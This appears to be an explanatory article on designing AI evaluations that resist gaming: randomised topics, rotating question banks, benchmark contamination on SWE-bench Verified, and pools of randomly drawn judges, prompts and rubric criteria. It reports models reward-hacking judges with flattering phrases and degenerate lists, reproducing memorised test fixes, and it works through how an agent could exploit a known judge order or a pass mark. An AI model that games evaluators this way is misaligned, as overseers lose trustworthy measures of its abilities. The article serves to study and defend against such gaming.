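Suppose an exam covers 20 of the 100 topics on a syllabus, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 to a student (the numbers are again invented). If learning a topic takes effort equivalent to 1 on the same scale, students who know in advance which topics will be tested learn only those 20, while students who don't know learn all 100, because a 20% chance of gaining 10 is worth 2. If the effort is equivalent to 5, students who know the topics still learn 20, but the others learn nothing. Hiding the topics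 makes students learn more only if the effort of learning one is less than the reward multiplied by the share of topics tested. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements when learning takes students a lot of effort.

An AI evaluator that can afford to test only a few of several hundred possible tasks faces the same choice. A small developer that would gain little business from a good score may ignore the evaluation altogether. Announcing a few important tasks would at least get that developer to work on those. A rich company that depends on its ranking is more like the student who learns easily.

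### Uncertain rewards and the fear of a bad draw

Ederer and colleagues study a worker who has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier. His employer doesn't know, and wants both done. They show that if the employer announces fixed pay rates for each task, it cannot get both kinds of worker to do some of each, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate, and hide the result until the worker has chosen how much effort to put into each. A worker who neglects one task might then earn the lower rate for most of his work. If he dislikes risk, he will protect himself by doing some of both.

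As long as he works on both tasks, the difference between his efforts is

ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, β is the higher pay rate, kβ is the lower one, and r measures his dislike of risk. Suppose the harder task costs 1.5 times as much, the higher rate is 1 and the lower rate is 0. With r = 4, about 65% of his effort goes to the easier task. With r = 2, this rises to 78%, and with r = 1 he does only the easier task. A worker who doesn't mind risk at all looks only at the average pay rate, which is the same for both tasks, so the coin toss has no effect on how he divides his effort.

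In the four-task example, diminishing returns were enough to make a developer spread its effort, even though it cared only about its expected score. In this model the harder task always costs the same multiple of the easier one, so only the worker's dislike of risk can produce balance. The risk has a price, because he demands higher pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues find that fixed, public pay rates are better in any of four situations:

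- the employer knows which task the worker finds easier
- the worker finds both equally easy
- he doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both
- the employer's need for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for the easier task

Uncertain rates can be better when balance is important and the worker's hidden preference is weak, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure the work precisely.

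AI evaluators usually don't pay developers, so they would not pay for this risk directly. A developer that dislikes an unpredictable test might instead refuse to take part or promote its results on a different test.

### When the effort is only for show

In all these models, effort produces something useful. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies effort that changes only appearances, such as adopting a judge's favourite vocabulary. Here randomness is meant to make the effort not worth making.

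In their simplest case, half the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a value of 1. Faking a 2 costs half as much as acceptance is worth. If the evaluator accepts everyone with a 2, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and the evaluator is right about only 50% of applicants. If the evaluator instead commits to accepting everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, faking raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth exactly what faking costs, so nobody gains by faking. The evaluator is then right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

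A predictable rule can do just as well if the evaluator can set the threshold higher than the level that makes an applicant qualified. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, features run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and each step up takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A published threshold of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because an unqualified applicant would have to climb at least three steps and would gain nothing. But qualified applicants at 50 and 51 must waste effort reaching 52. Braverman and Garg prove that if this waste counts against the evaluator, then under fairly general assumptions about the effort needed to change a feature, some rule that gives nobody a reason to fake is at least as good as any other. Such a rule usually involves randomness.

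The evaluator also has to keep using its random rule once nobody is faking. It could then judge everyone correctly by accepting only the 2s, but applicants who expect this switch will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the evaluator this incentive to switch. Truong and colleagues' evaluator has no such incentive, because its payoff depends on the model the developer has already built and not on the score. But an evaluator that uses scores to approve or reject models does have this incentive. The law may also require evaluators to give identical applicants the same decision. And where many evaluators judge the same applicants, each has little reason to keep to a random rule for the benefit of all.

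Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the evaluator's information while keeping the decision rule fixed. An evaluator can more easily commit to limiting what it will see than to ignoring useful information it already has.

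## How is a rotating question bank run, and does it keep scores meaningful?

Exam boards have run question banks for decades, and AI evaluators can borrow most of their methods. The main difference is that a student sits an exam once or twice, whereas an AI developer can submit new versions of a model for years and keep a copy of every question.

### From plan to retirement

An exam board first plans how many questions it needs on each topic. Its writers then produce more than that, because some will turn out to be ambiguous, too easy or wrong. OpenAI filtered questions in a similar way in 2024 to build SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 existing problems, and 500 remained.

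New questions then need a tryout. Exam boards mix them into a live exam, record the answers and leave them out of the candidates' scores. The answers show how hard each question is, and the board uses them to calibrate the bank. A simple model for this gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is three units above it has a 95% chance. In this model, the information a question gives about a candidate is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance but only 0.05 at 95%. A question that every leading model answers correctly therefore tells the evaluator almost nothing about which model is better.

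Questions are harder to calibrate for AI models than for human candidates. An exam board may need as many as 1,000 candidates to try out a question, and no evaluator has 1,000 different models near the frontier. The share of correct answers to a medium-difficulty question has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 candidates and 11 with 20 models. Running each model several times measures those 20 models more precisely but doesn't help predict how the next one will do.

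For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, leaves 30 of the original 70 questions out of its version of CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. The best model scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved all of the omitted questions, it would score 84% on the full 70, so retiring easy questions lowers scores even when the models haven't changed. Keeping scores comparable then requires anchor questions or some other link between versions of the test.

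Once the bank is calibrated, the evaluator can assemble test forms. In linear-on-the-fly testing, a program draws a different form for each candidate, but every form has the same mix of topics and about the same difficulty. *LLMEval-Fair* draws questions in a similar way, although its quotas do not cover difficulty. After each round, the evaluator records who received which questions and retires any that are faulty, too easy or too exposed. The evaluator can then publish the retired questions so that outsiders can check them.

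### Limiting exposure

Random drawing exposes every question equally. An adaptive test uses the candidate's answers so far to choose the most informative next question. This can halve the length of a test, but the program picks the best questions repeatedly, which exposes them more than the rest.

Exam boards often limit how frequently a question appears with the Sympson–Hetter method. Each question has a number *k* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the program will use the question after choosing it. Otherwise the program moves on to the next most informative one. If the program would choose a question in 80% of tests and the board wants to limit its exposure to 20%, *k* is 0.25. Since holding back one question increases the use of others, the board has to adjust the *k* values through repeated simulations.

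The limit applies to the average across all candidates, so a question can still appear in nearly every test given to candidates of similar ability. This would be a serious problem for AI evaluation, because the leading models are close in ability and an adaptive test would give them many of the same hard questions.

The limit also depends on each candidate taking the test only once. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model has a 99% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>) of seeing a given question that appears in 20% of tests. An AI evaluator should therefore count exposure across all of a developer's submissions. Fully random forms are the safest choice, but they need more questions than an adaptive test to measure a model equally well.

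### Questions from templates

An evaluator can produce more questions by generating variants. A specialist writes a template, such as a problem about how long a tap takes to fill a tank, and a program fills in the details. With 20 volumes, 20 flow rates and 10 settings, this template gives 4,000 questions. Changing the numbers or turning the tank into a swimming pool should barely affect the difficulty, so the evaluator may need to calibrate only the template. Adding a leak to the tank changes the reasoning required, so the evaluator would treat the result as a new template.

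Variants make memorised answers useless, but they do little against an agent that has learned how to solve the template. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 20 variants of each of 100 templates, and each form draws 200 questions at random. After two rounds, an agent has seen only 19% of the questions but nearly 99% of the templates. The evaluator should therefore track which templates an agent has seen, as well as which questions.

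### What redrawing can buy

If each round draws 200 questions at random from the same bank of 2,000 and nobody replaces any questions, two forms share 200 × 200 / 2,000 = 20 questions on average, and usually between 12 and 28. After *t* rounds, the share of the bank that has appeared at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table shows an agent that correctly answers 60% of new questions and every question it has seen before. This is a worst case, since an agent may forget questions or fail to work out the hidden answers.

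| Rounds completed | Share of the bank already used | Agent's expected score in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 64 |
| 7 | 52% | 81 |
| 22 | 90% | 96 |

Because the evaluator redraws the questions, the agent's score rises gradually and looks just like real improvement. With one fixed form, the score would have jumped to 100 in the second round, which would have looked suspicious.

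An evaluator could shuffle the questions once and divide them into ten forms, which would avoid repeats for ten rounds. If each form were instead drawn at random from the full bank, 35% of the questions in those ten rounds would be repeats. Random redrawing becomes useful when the evaluator has to reuse questions, because an agent cannot predict which of the 2,000 will come next and has to learn them all.

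Keeping repeats down permanently requires replacement. If the evaluator replaces *R* used questions with new ones after every round, the share of each form that agents have seen settles at

1 − R/200

The number of new questions supplied each round determines how familiar the test eventually becomes. If 100 questions are replaced each round, half of each 200-question form will eventually be familiar. Replacing 150 lowers that to a quarter, and only replacing all 200 keeps every form new. A larger bank delays that level of familiarity but doesn't change it. A bank of 20,000 questions would take ten times as long to reach it as a bank of 2,000.

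Supplying new questions is difficult. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but has "a much clearer playbook" than creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### Four schemes

LiveBench, which White and colleagues launched in 2024, replaces its questions on a schedule. It takes questions from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and scores the answers against known solutions. The original plan was to update the test monthly and renew it completely every six months. This limits how long a leaked question can affect the score. But all the questions count in every round, so if a sixth of them change each month, five-sixths of each new test has already appeared.

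AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, relies mainly on keeping prompts hidden. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts covering 12 types of hazard. Half were for practice and half were hidden for official tests. Developers can train on the practice prompts but not directly on the hidden ones. Practice prompts can still teach a model what the hazards look like in a prompt, which may make it safer in general or only on prompts of this style. The hidden prompts also become a little less secret with each official test, because they are sent to a company's system.

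PeerBench, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the two approaches. Questions stay secret until the test, which models take under supervision. The evaluator later publishes the used questions, while new ones continually enter the bank. This would come close to the full replacement in the formula above if contributors wrote enough good questions. Cheng and colleagues argue for this design but do not test whether it makes scores more meaningful.

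Artificial Analysis has moved quickly towards private tests. Its Intelligence Index combines scores from several benchmarks, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make gaming harder. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as saturated. The next major version, in October, raised the private share to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests, of which five are private:

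| Private test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real software | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge and guessing | 15% |
| CritPt v2 | research-level physics | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | office software workflows | 5% |

The October version also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models are those whose weights are available to download or soon will be. Harder or newer tasks are a more likely explanation for the wider gap than developers of open models having gamed the public tests but not the private ones, because the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was furthest behind on two tests that are not private. It scored 37% against the leader's 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and 34% against 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science,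 which tests scientific work at a computer terminal.

The update to AA-Omniscience is more direct evidence about leaks. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that it had published or that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6. They would probably have fallen more if models had relied heavily on the published questions. But the result is only suggestive, because removing easy questions also lowers scores and correcting faulty ones can raise them.

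### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen to a public test that nobody refreshes. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a software problem, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The problems, projects and human fixes are all public. Most major developers reported scores on it, but progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to do the same.

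One reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task's tests only worked if the code contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

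The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks OpenAI selected for being hard, but the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the test "Flawed". If no model could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that score, so the test probably caused part of the slowdown.

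OpenAI's other reason was that models had already been exposed to the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. The reasoning also included roughly when the setting was introduced, based on the release notes for Django, the software project used in the task.

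The two faults made each other worse. When a test accepts only one function name, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that has only solved the problem. But OpenAI did not estimate how many of the models' points came from memory. Some of this knowledge is also legitimate, since an experienced Django programmer might remember the release notes too.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. Its check for memorization had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then carried out a similar audit, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that share also holds for the public tasks, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken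 ones. It may have guessed or memorized what their tests required, or the tests may have been too lenient.

Both tests took their tasks from the history of software projects, where the original programmers had written the checks for their own fix and not for every valid solution. Replacing the tasks did not solve this problem, because the new ones came from the same process. Trying out each task first would have been more useful, ideally by having several independent programmers solve it before it counted towards a score.

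### Do private tests last longer?

Many evaluators assume that private tests stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, checked this on 60 language benchmarks. They define saturation as the point at which a test can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and measure it with an index:

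S = exp(−[(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE]<sup>2</sup>)

Here s<sub>1</sub> is the best score, s<sub>5</sub> is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level the study calls high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private and public benchmarks had similar saturation index values, and they advise against relying on private test sets alone. The advice is sensible, but this comparison is weak support for it because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about once in 15 times. The study compared index values, which contain more information than a count of saturated benchmarks, but four benchmarks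 are still too few to rule out a large benefit from keeping tests private. It also measured how saturated the benchmarks were at one moment, not how quickly they became saturated.

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would not dominate. A test with 1,000 questions is therefore treated as if it had about 32, which makes its standard error 5.6 times larger. The last column of this table converts the study's figures back to the usual standard error.

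| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth (points) | Saturation index | Gap in usual standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

Akhtar and colleagues classify LiveCodeBench as saturated, although its gap of 2.9 standard errors would normally count as a real difference. When they used the usual standard error instead, the 60 benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% kept the same saturation level out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

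The study's two most consistent predictors of saturation were age and size. The index itself partly depends on size, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Age had a modest effect. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that good questions may matter more than secrecy.

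LiveBench had one of the highest index values in the study despite its regular updates. Its top five models scored around 79% and were about 1 point apart, which is too close to separate them by any standard. The updates may still have worked, because several companies may have built equally capable models, which should get equal scores on new questions. The index cannot distinguish this from a stale test on which every model has memorised the same answers. The study calls a cluster of scores well below the maximum "stagnation", and notes that such a test may separate models again after a technical advance.

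Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates and rotating hidden questions, arguing that a fixed test is easier to target. This is plausible, but their data do not test it. To test it directly, an evaluator would need to write one large set of questions, publish a random half, hide the rest, and track new models' scores on both halves for several years.

### Leaks, practice and real progress

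Rising scores can make a test less useful. Scores may rise because agents have seen the questions, practised that type of task, or become better at the work, and the evaluator needs to respond differently to each cause.

To detect leaks, the evaluator can compare scores on used questions with scores on new ones that the same writers produced to the same plan. At typical scores of 60 to 65%, each set needs about 1,500 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in one model's score. Few evaluators can write that many each round, but averaging the drop over many models reduces the number somewhat. Asking models what they remember, as OpenAI did, takes less work and can prove that a leak exists, but it cannot measure the leak's effect on the score. If questions have leaked, the evaluator can solve the problem by replacing them.

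Replacing questions this way does not remove the effect of practice with a type of task, which is hard to tell apart from real progress. The 57-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is an example. OpenAI had found little memorisation there in February, so remembered fixes probably don't explain most of the gain, but the models may have become better programmers or merely better at this format. An evaluator that can train the models itself can investigate this with the equal-practice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Otherwise, it can use a different kind of test for the same ability, such as FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code partly on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. The best model scored 46% on FrontierCode in October, but that does not prove that the SWE-Bench Pro gains came only from practice with the format, since FrontierCode may simply be harder. Stronger evidence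 would be a series of models that improved greatly on SWE-Bench Pro but hardly at all on FrontierCode.

If the gains also appear on new questions and on different kinds of test, the models have most likely improved. In that case, hiding or redrawing the old test's questions would not make it useful again for comparing the best models. The evaluator needs harder questions or has to start measuring something else.

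## What changes when each answer is scored by a judge drawn from a pool?

New questions do not stop an agent from tailoring its answers to the judge, so an evaluator can also keep a pool of judges and choose one for each answer. This costs no more than using a single judge, but the benefit is limited because an agent can adapt to the average of the pool just as it can to a single judge.

### Five designs compared

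Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 answers to score and three judges that cost the same to run.

| Design | Judge calls | What raises the agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge | 1,000 | Pleasing that judge |
| Full panel on every answer | 3,000 | Pleasing the panel, under whatever rule combines its scores |
| Judges in turn | 1,000 | Pleasing the three on average, or each one separately if the agent knows the order |
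| A random judge for each round | 1,000 | Pleasing the three on average, or the current judge if the agent can adapt within the round |
| One judge with random prompts or criteria | 1,000 | Pleasing that judge on average across the prompts or criteria |

The full panel requires three times as many judgments as the other options. The agent also learns the most from it if the evaluator publishes each judge's scores separately, because the scores for every answer then show what all three judges like. When only one judge marks each answer, the agent learns about one judge at a time. If the evaluator doesn't reveal which judge it was, the agent sees only a mix of scores from different judges.

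The effect of drawing a new judge each round depends heavily on whether a round is a single training step or a monthly test. A model changes very little in one training step, so drawing a new judge for each step exposes it to something close to the pool's average. A month of repeated scoring is long enough to train a model to suit whichever judge is in use, so monthly draws can amount to a series of fixed judges.

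### The average is still a target

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. With several judges, the score that judge *k* gives answer *y* is

s<sub>k</sub>(y) = q(y) + b<sub>k</sub>(y) + noise

where *q* is quality and *b<sub>k</sub>* is that judge's bias. If the evaluator draws one of K judges with equal probability, and the noise averages zero, the expected score is

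q(y) + [b<sub>1</sub>(y) + … + b<sub>K</sub>(y)] / K

An answer's expected score is the same whether one judge is drawn from the pool or the scores of the full panel are averaged. An agent that maximises its expected score therefore has the same best answer under both designs.

In an invented example, a trick lowers an answer's quality by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but earns a bonus of 0.30 from judge A and nothing from judges B and C. If A marks every answer, the trick raises the score by 0.15. If the evaluator picks one of the three judges at random for each answer, with equal probability, the average bonus is 0.10, so the trick lowers the score by 0.05 on average. Averaging the scores of all three judges would produce the same loss but require three times as many judgments. The protection comes from including B and C, and the unpredictability of the draw adds nothing to it.

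A trick raises the expected score if its average bonus across the pool is larger than the points it loses through lower quality. If A's bonus were 0.60, the trick would gain 0.05 even under the equal draw. If only A rewarded it, the pool would need at least five judges for the trick to lower the expected score. A trick that doesn't reduce quality raises the expected score in a pool of any size, as long as one judge rewards it and none penalises it. The preamble in Wahi's contract reviewer may have been a trick of this kind, since the system's precision stayed the same.

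Drawing judges at random makes the feedback noisier. An agent that compares answers with and without the trick sees a gain of 0.15 a third of the time and a loss of 0.15 otherwise. It needs about 32 comparisons before the average loss of 0.05 is twice its standard error. With the full panel, a single comparison would show the loss if there were no other noise. Training runs usually score thousands of answers, so the delay is short.

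Experiments with full panels suggest what random drawing would do. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

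Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. They did not try drawing one of the four at random for each question, but this would have given the same expected reward, so accuracy should have collapsed then too. Showing the evaluator the correct answer to 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse, so it helped much more than adding three evaluators.

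### Where a random draw and a full panel differ

The result above compares a random draw with a panel's mean, but a panel can also combine its scores in other ways. If it uses the lowest of its three scores, the trick loses 0.15 however high judge A scores it. A random draw cannot reproduce this, because one judge's score does not reveal the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several learned scorers conservatively usually outperformed using a single scorer. With a suitable penalty for drifting from the starting model, this approach eliminated overoptimisation in the study's reinforcement learning runs. Conservative scoring still fails on tricks that every judge rewards, as Zhou found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026).

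The equivalence also fails when there is a pass mark. Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 0.70. Using the trick lowers its quality to 0.55, so judge A gives it 0.85 and the other two judges give it 0.55.

| Pass mark | Answer | Chance of passing with the panel's mean | Chance of passing with one random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | With the trick | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | Honest | 1 | 1 |
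| 0.60 | With the trick | 1 | 1/3 |

When the pass mark is high, the random draw gives the agent a reason to use the trick that it would not have under the panel. When the pass mark is low, an answer that uses the trick passes under the panel but may fail under the random draw. The random draw makes the trick a gamble, which can help an agent that would otherwise fail but hurt one that would otherwise pass.

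The same happens when a developer has a single submission and one judge marks all of it. If the leading model is 0.10 ahead, honest answers will certainly lose, but the trick wins whenever the evaluator draws A. A developer that can submit repeatedly and keep its best score has an even stronger reason to use the trick. With two independent draws, its chance of getting A at least once is 5/9, which is enough for the trick to produce a net gain on average. Drawing a separate judge for each answer makes the result depend much less on luck. Over 200 answers, the trick's average bonus would nearly always be between 0.08 and 0.12, which is less than the score it gives up.

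An agent's knowledge of the pool matters too. A developer that has never seen the scores must guess which judges are in the pool, and will use the trick if it believes that A does more than half of the marking. A model in training doesn't have to guess, because it learns the trick's average effect from its rewards. That average holds only while the evaluator keeps drawing from the same pool. If the evaluator replaces A with a judge that doesn't reward the trick, the trick loses 0.15 on every answer, and an agent that habitually uses it has to unlearn it.

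Some training methods do not maximise the expected score. GRPO, for example, rescales the scores within each group of answers to the same question. Suppose the evaluator draws one judge per group, and half the answers in each group use a trick but are otherwise as good as the rest. If the trick lowers an answer's score by 0.15 with every judge and raises it by 0.60 with A alone, the tricky answers score 0.45 higher than the others under A and 0.15 lower under B and C. On average they score 0.05 higher, so a full panel would reinforce the trick. But with one judge per group, rescaling gives the higher-scoring half +1 and the other half −1, whatever the size of the gap. The tricky answers get +1 from A and −1 from both B and C, so training discourages the trick.

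Rescaling can also work in the agent's favour. Suppose a trick lowers an answer's score by 0.15 under every judge but adds 0.20 under judges A and B. It loses slightly when the full panel scores each answer, but comes out ahead in two groups out of three when judges are drawn at random. In this simplified case, GRPO turns the average into a majority vote. The effect is weaker in real groups, where answers also differ in other ways.

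### Judges in turn

Random drawing can also, by chance, give one model the lenient judges more often than its rivals. Taking the judges in turn avoids this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) developed the idea in *CyclicJudge* to get a whole panel's average opinion for the price of one judge.

They divide the variation in scores into four parts. S is the variance between questions, G the variance between a model's answers to the same question, J the variance between judges' average scores, and R whatever remains. If *k* of the K judges mark *m* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of the model's average score is

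S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmk) + (J/k) × (K − k)/(K − 1)

The first three terms shrink as the evaluator adds questions. The last term depends only on the number of judges, so extra questions can't correct for one strict judge. It disappears only when all K judges take part.

Suppose the questions are fixed and the evaluator can afford N judge calls in total. Apart from S/*n*, which is the same in each case, the variance is

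- (KG + R)/N if all the judges mark every answer
- (G + J + R)/N if a random judge marks each answer
- (G + R)/N if the judges take turns

Using the full panel takes K calls per answer, so it scores fewer answers with the same number of calls. Drawing a judge at random for each answer may use some judges more than others. Having the judges take turns avoids both problems, so it is never worse than either method.

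Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are scored from 1 to 10. Five models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both answered the questions and served as judges. The next table shows the results with five judge calls per question. The standard errors are calculated from the study's variance estimates for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and exclude variation between questions. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the one the full panel ranked first using all the data.

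| Design | Answers per question | Standard error (points) | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 5 | 0.98 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 5 | 0.08 | 33% |
| All five judges on each answer | 1 | 0.08 | 27% |
| Judges in turn | 5 | 0.07 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order, but judges also score some models more generously than others. The Qwen judge scored its own model level with the leader, while the other four judges all put it last. With 50 calls per question, having the judges take turns gave a different leader in 0.2% of trials, compared with 6.7% when judges were drawn at random. With a single judge, the rate stayed near 50%.

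Many of these mistakes were harmless, since the panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart. On MindEval, a test based on simulated therapy sessions, a single judge picked a different leader from the panel's 20% of the time, but all three designs with several judges always picked the panel's leader. The study treats the panel's choice as correct, so it cannot detect errors that all five judges make. It also treats every judge call as costing the same, although prices vary widely between models.

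Zhu and colleagues designed the method to reduce judge bias and did not test it against an agent that optimises its score. Such an agent could exploit a fixed order. In the three-judge example, an agent that knows the order can save the trick for A's turns and gain 0.05 per answer on average instead of losing 0.05. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the questions before assigning the judges, so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic. If the evaluator keeps the shuffled order secret, the agent cannot tell whose turn it is, and each judge still marks the same number of answers.

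### Random judge prompts

An evaluator with only one judge model can vary that model's prompt. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library that does this as a defence against reward hacking. It draws a judge prompt at random for each call, so that an agent cannot fit one fixed prompt.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues did not compare fixed and random judge prompts, so they did not measure whether randomizing the prompts works. In their main experiment, an agent learned to search legal contracts, and its share of exactly correct answers rose from 60% to 69%. But it was rewarded for correct answers, good evidence and few searches, not for scores from a randomly prompted judge. They recommend the judge mainly for final evaluations, because calling it for every training answer is slow.

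By the argument above, an agent can still fit the average over the prompts. That average also probably reflects less variety than the average over a pool of different models. If a judge can't do the arithmetic in a question, rewording its instructions probably won't help. Random prompts should be most useful against tricks that depend on the wording, such as repeating a phrase from the rubric.

AgentTune can score a batch of answers in one call, in which case they all share a prompt. If it scores them separately, one answer may get a stricter prompt than a competing answer.

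*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial answers that also did well on Arena-Hard, and it warned against relying on a single judge or benchmark. Its ideas for future research include using several judges or prompts and updating them regularly.

### Random criteria

There is better evidence for varying the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, averaging about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to separate test questions. The reference judge costs 20 times as much per token, so it would have been too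 expensive to use on every training answer.

With ordinary training, the two judges' scores rose together and then diverged. On HealthBench-Hard, the harder part of a medical benchmark, the 8B model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and every science answer reached the length limit.

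Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, but always keeps at least three. The judge still marks the whole rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. All 16 answers to a question share the same random selection of criteria. If each answer had its own selection, one of two equally good answers that meet different criteria might score much higher by luck, and training would reinforce it.

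The table shows the average reference score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

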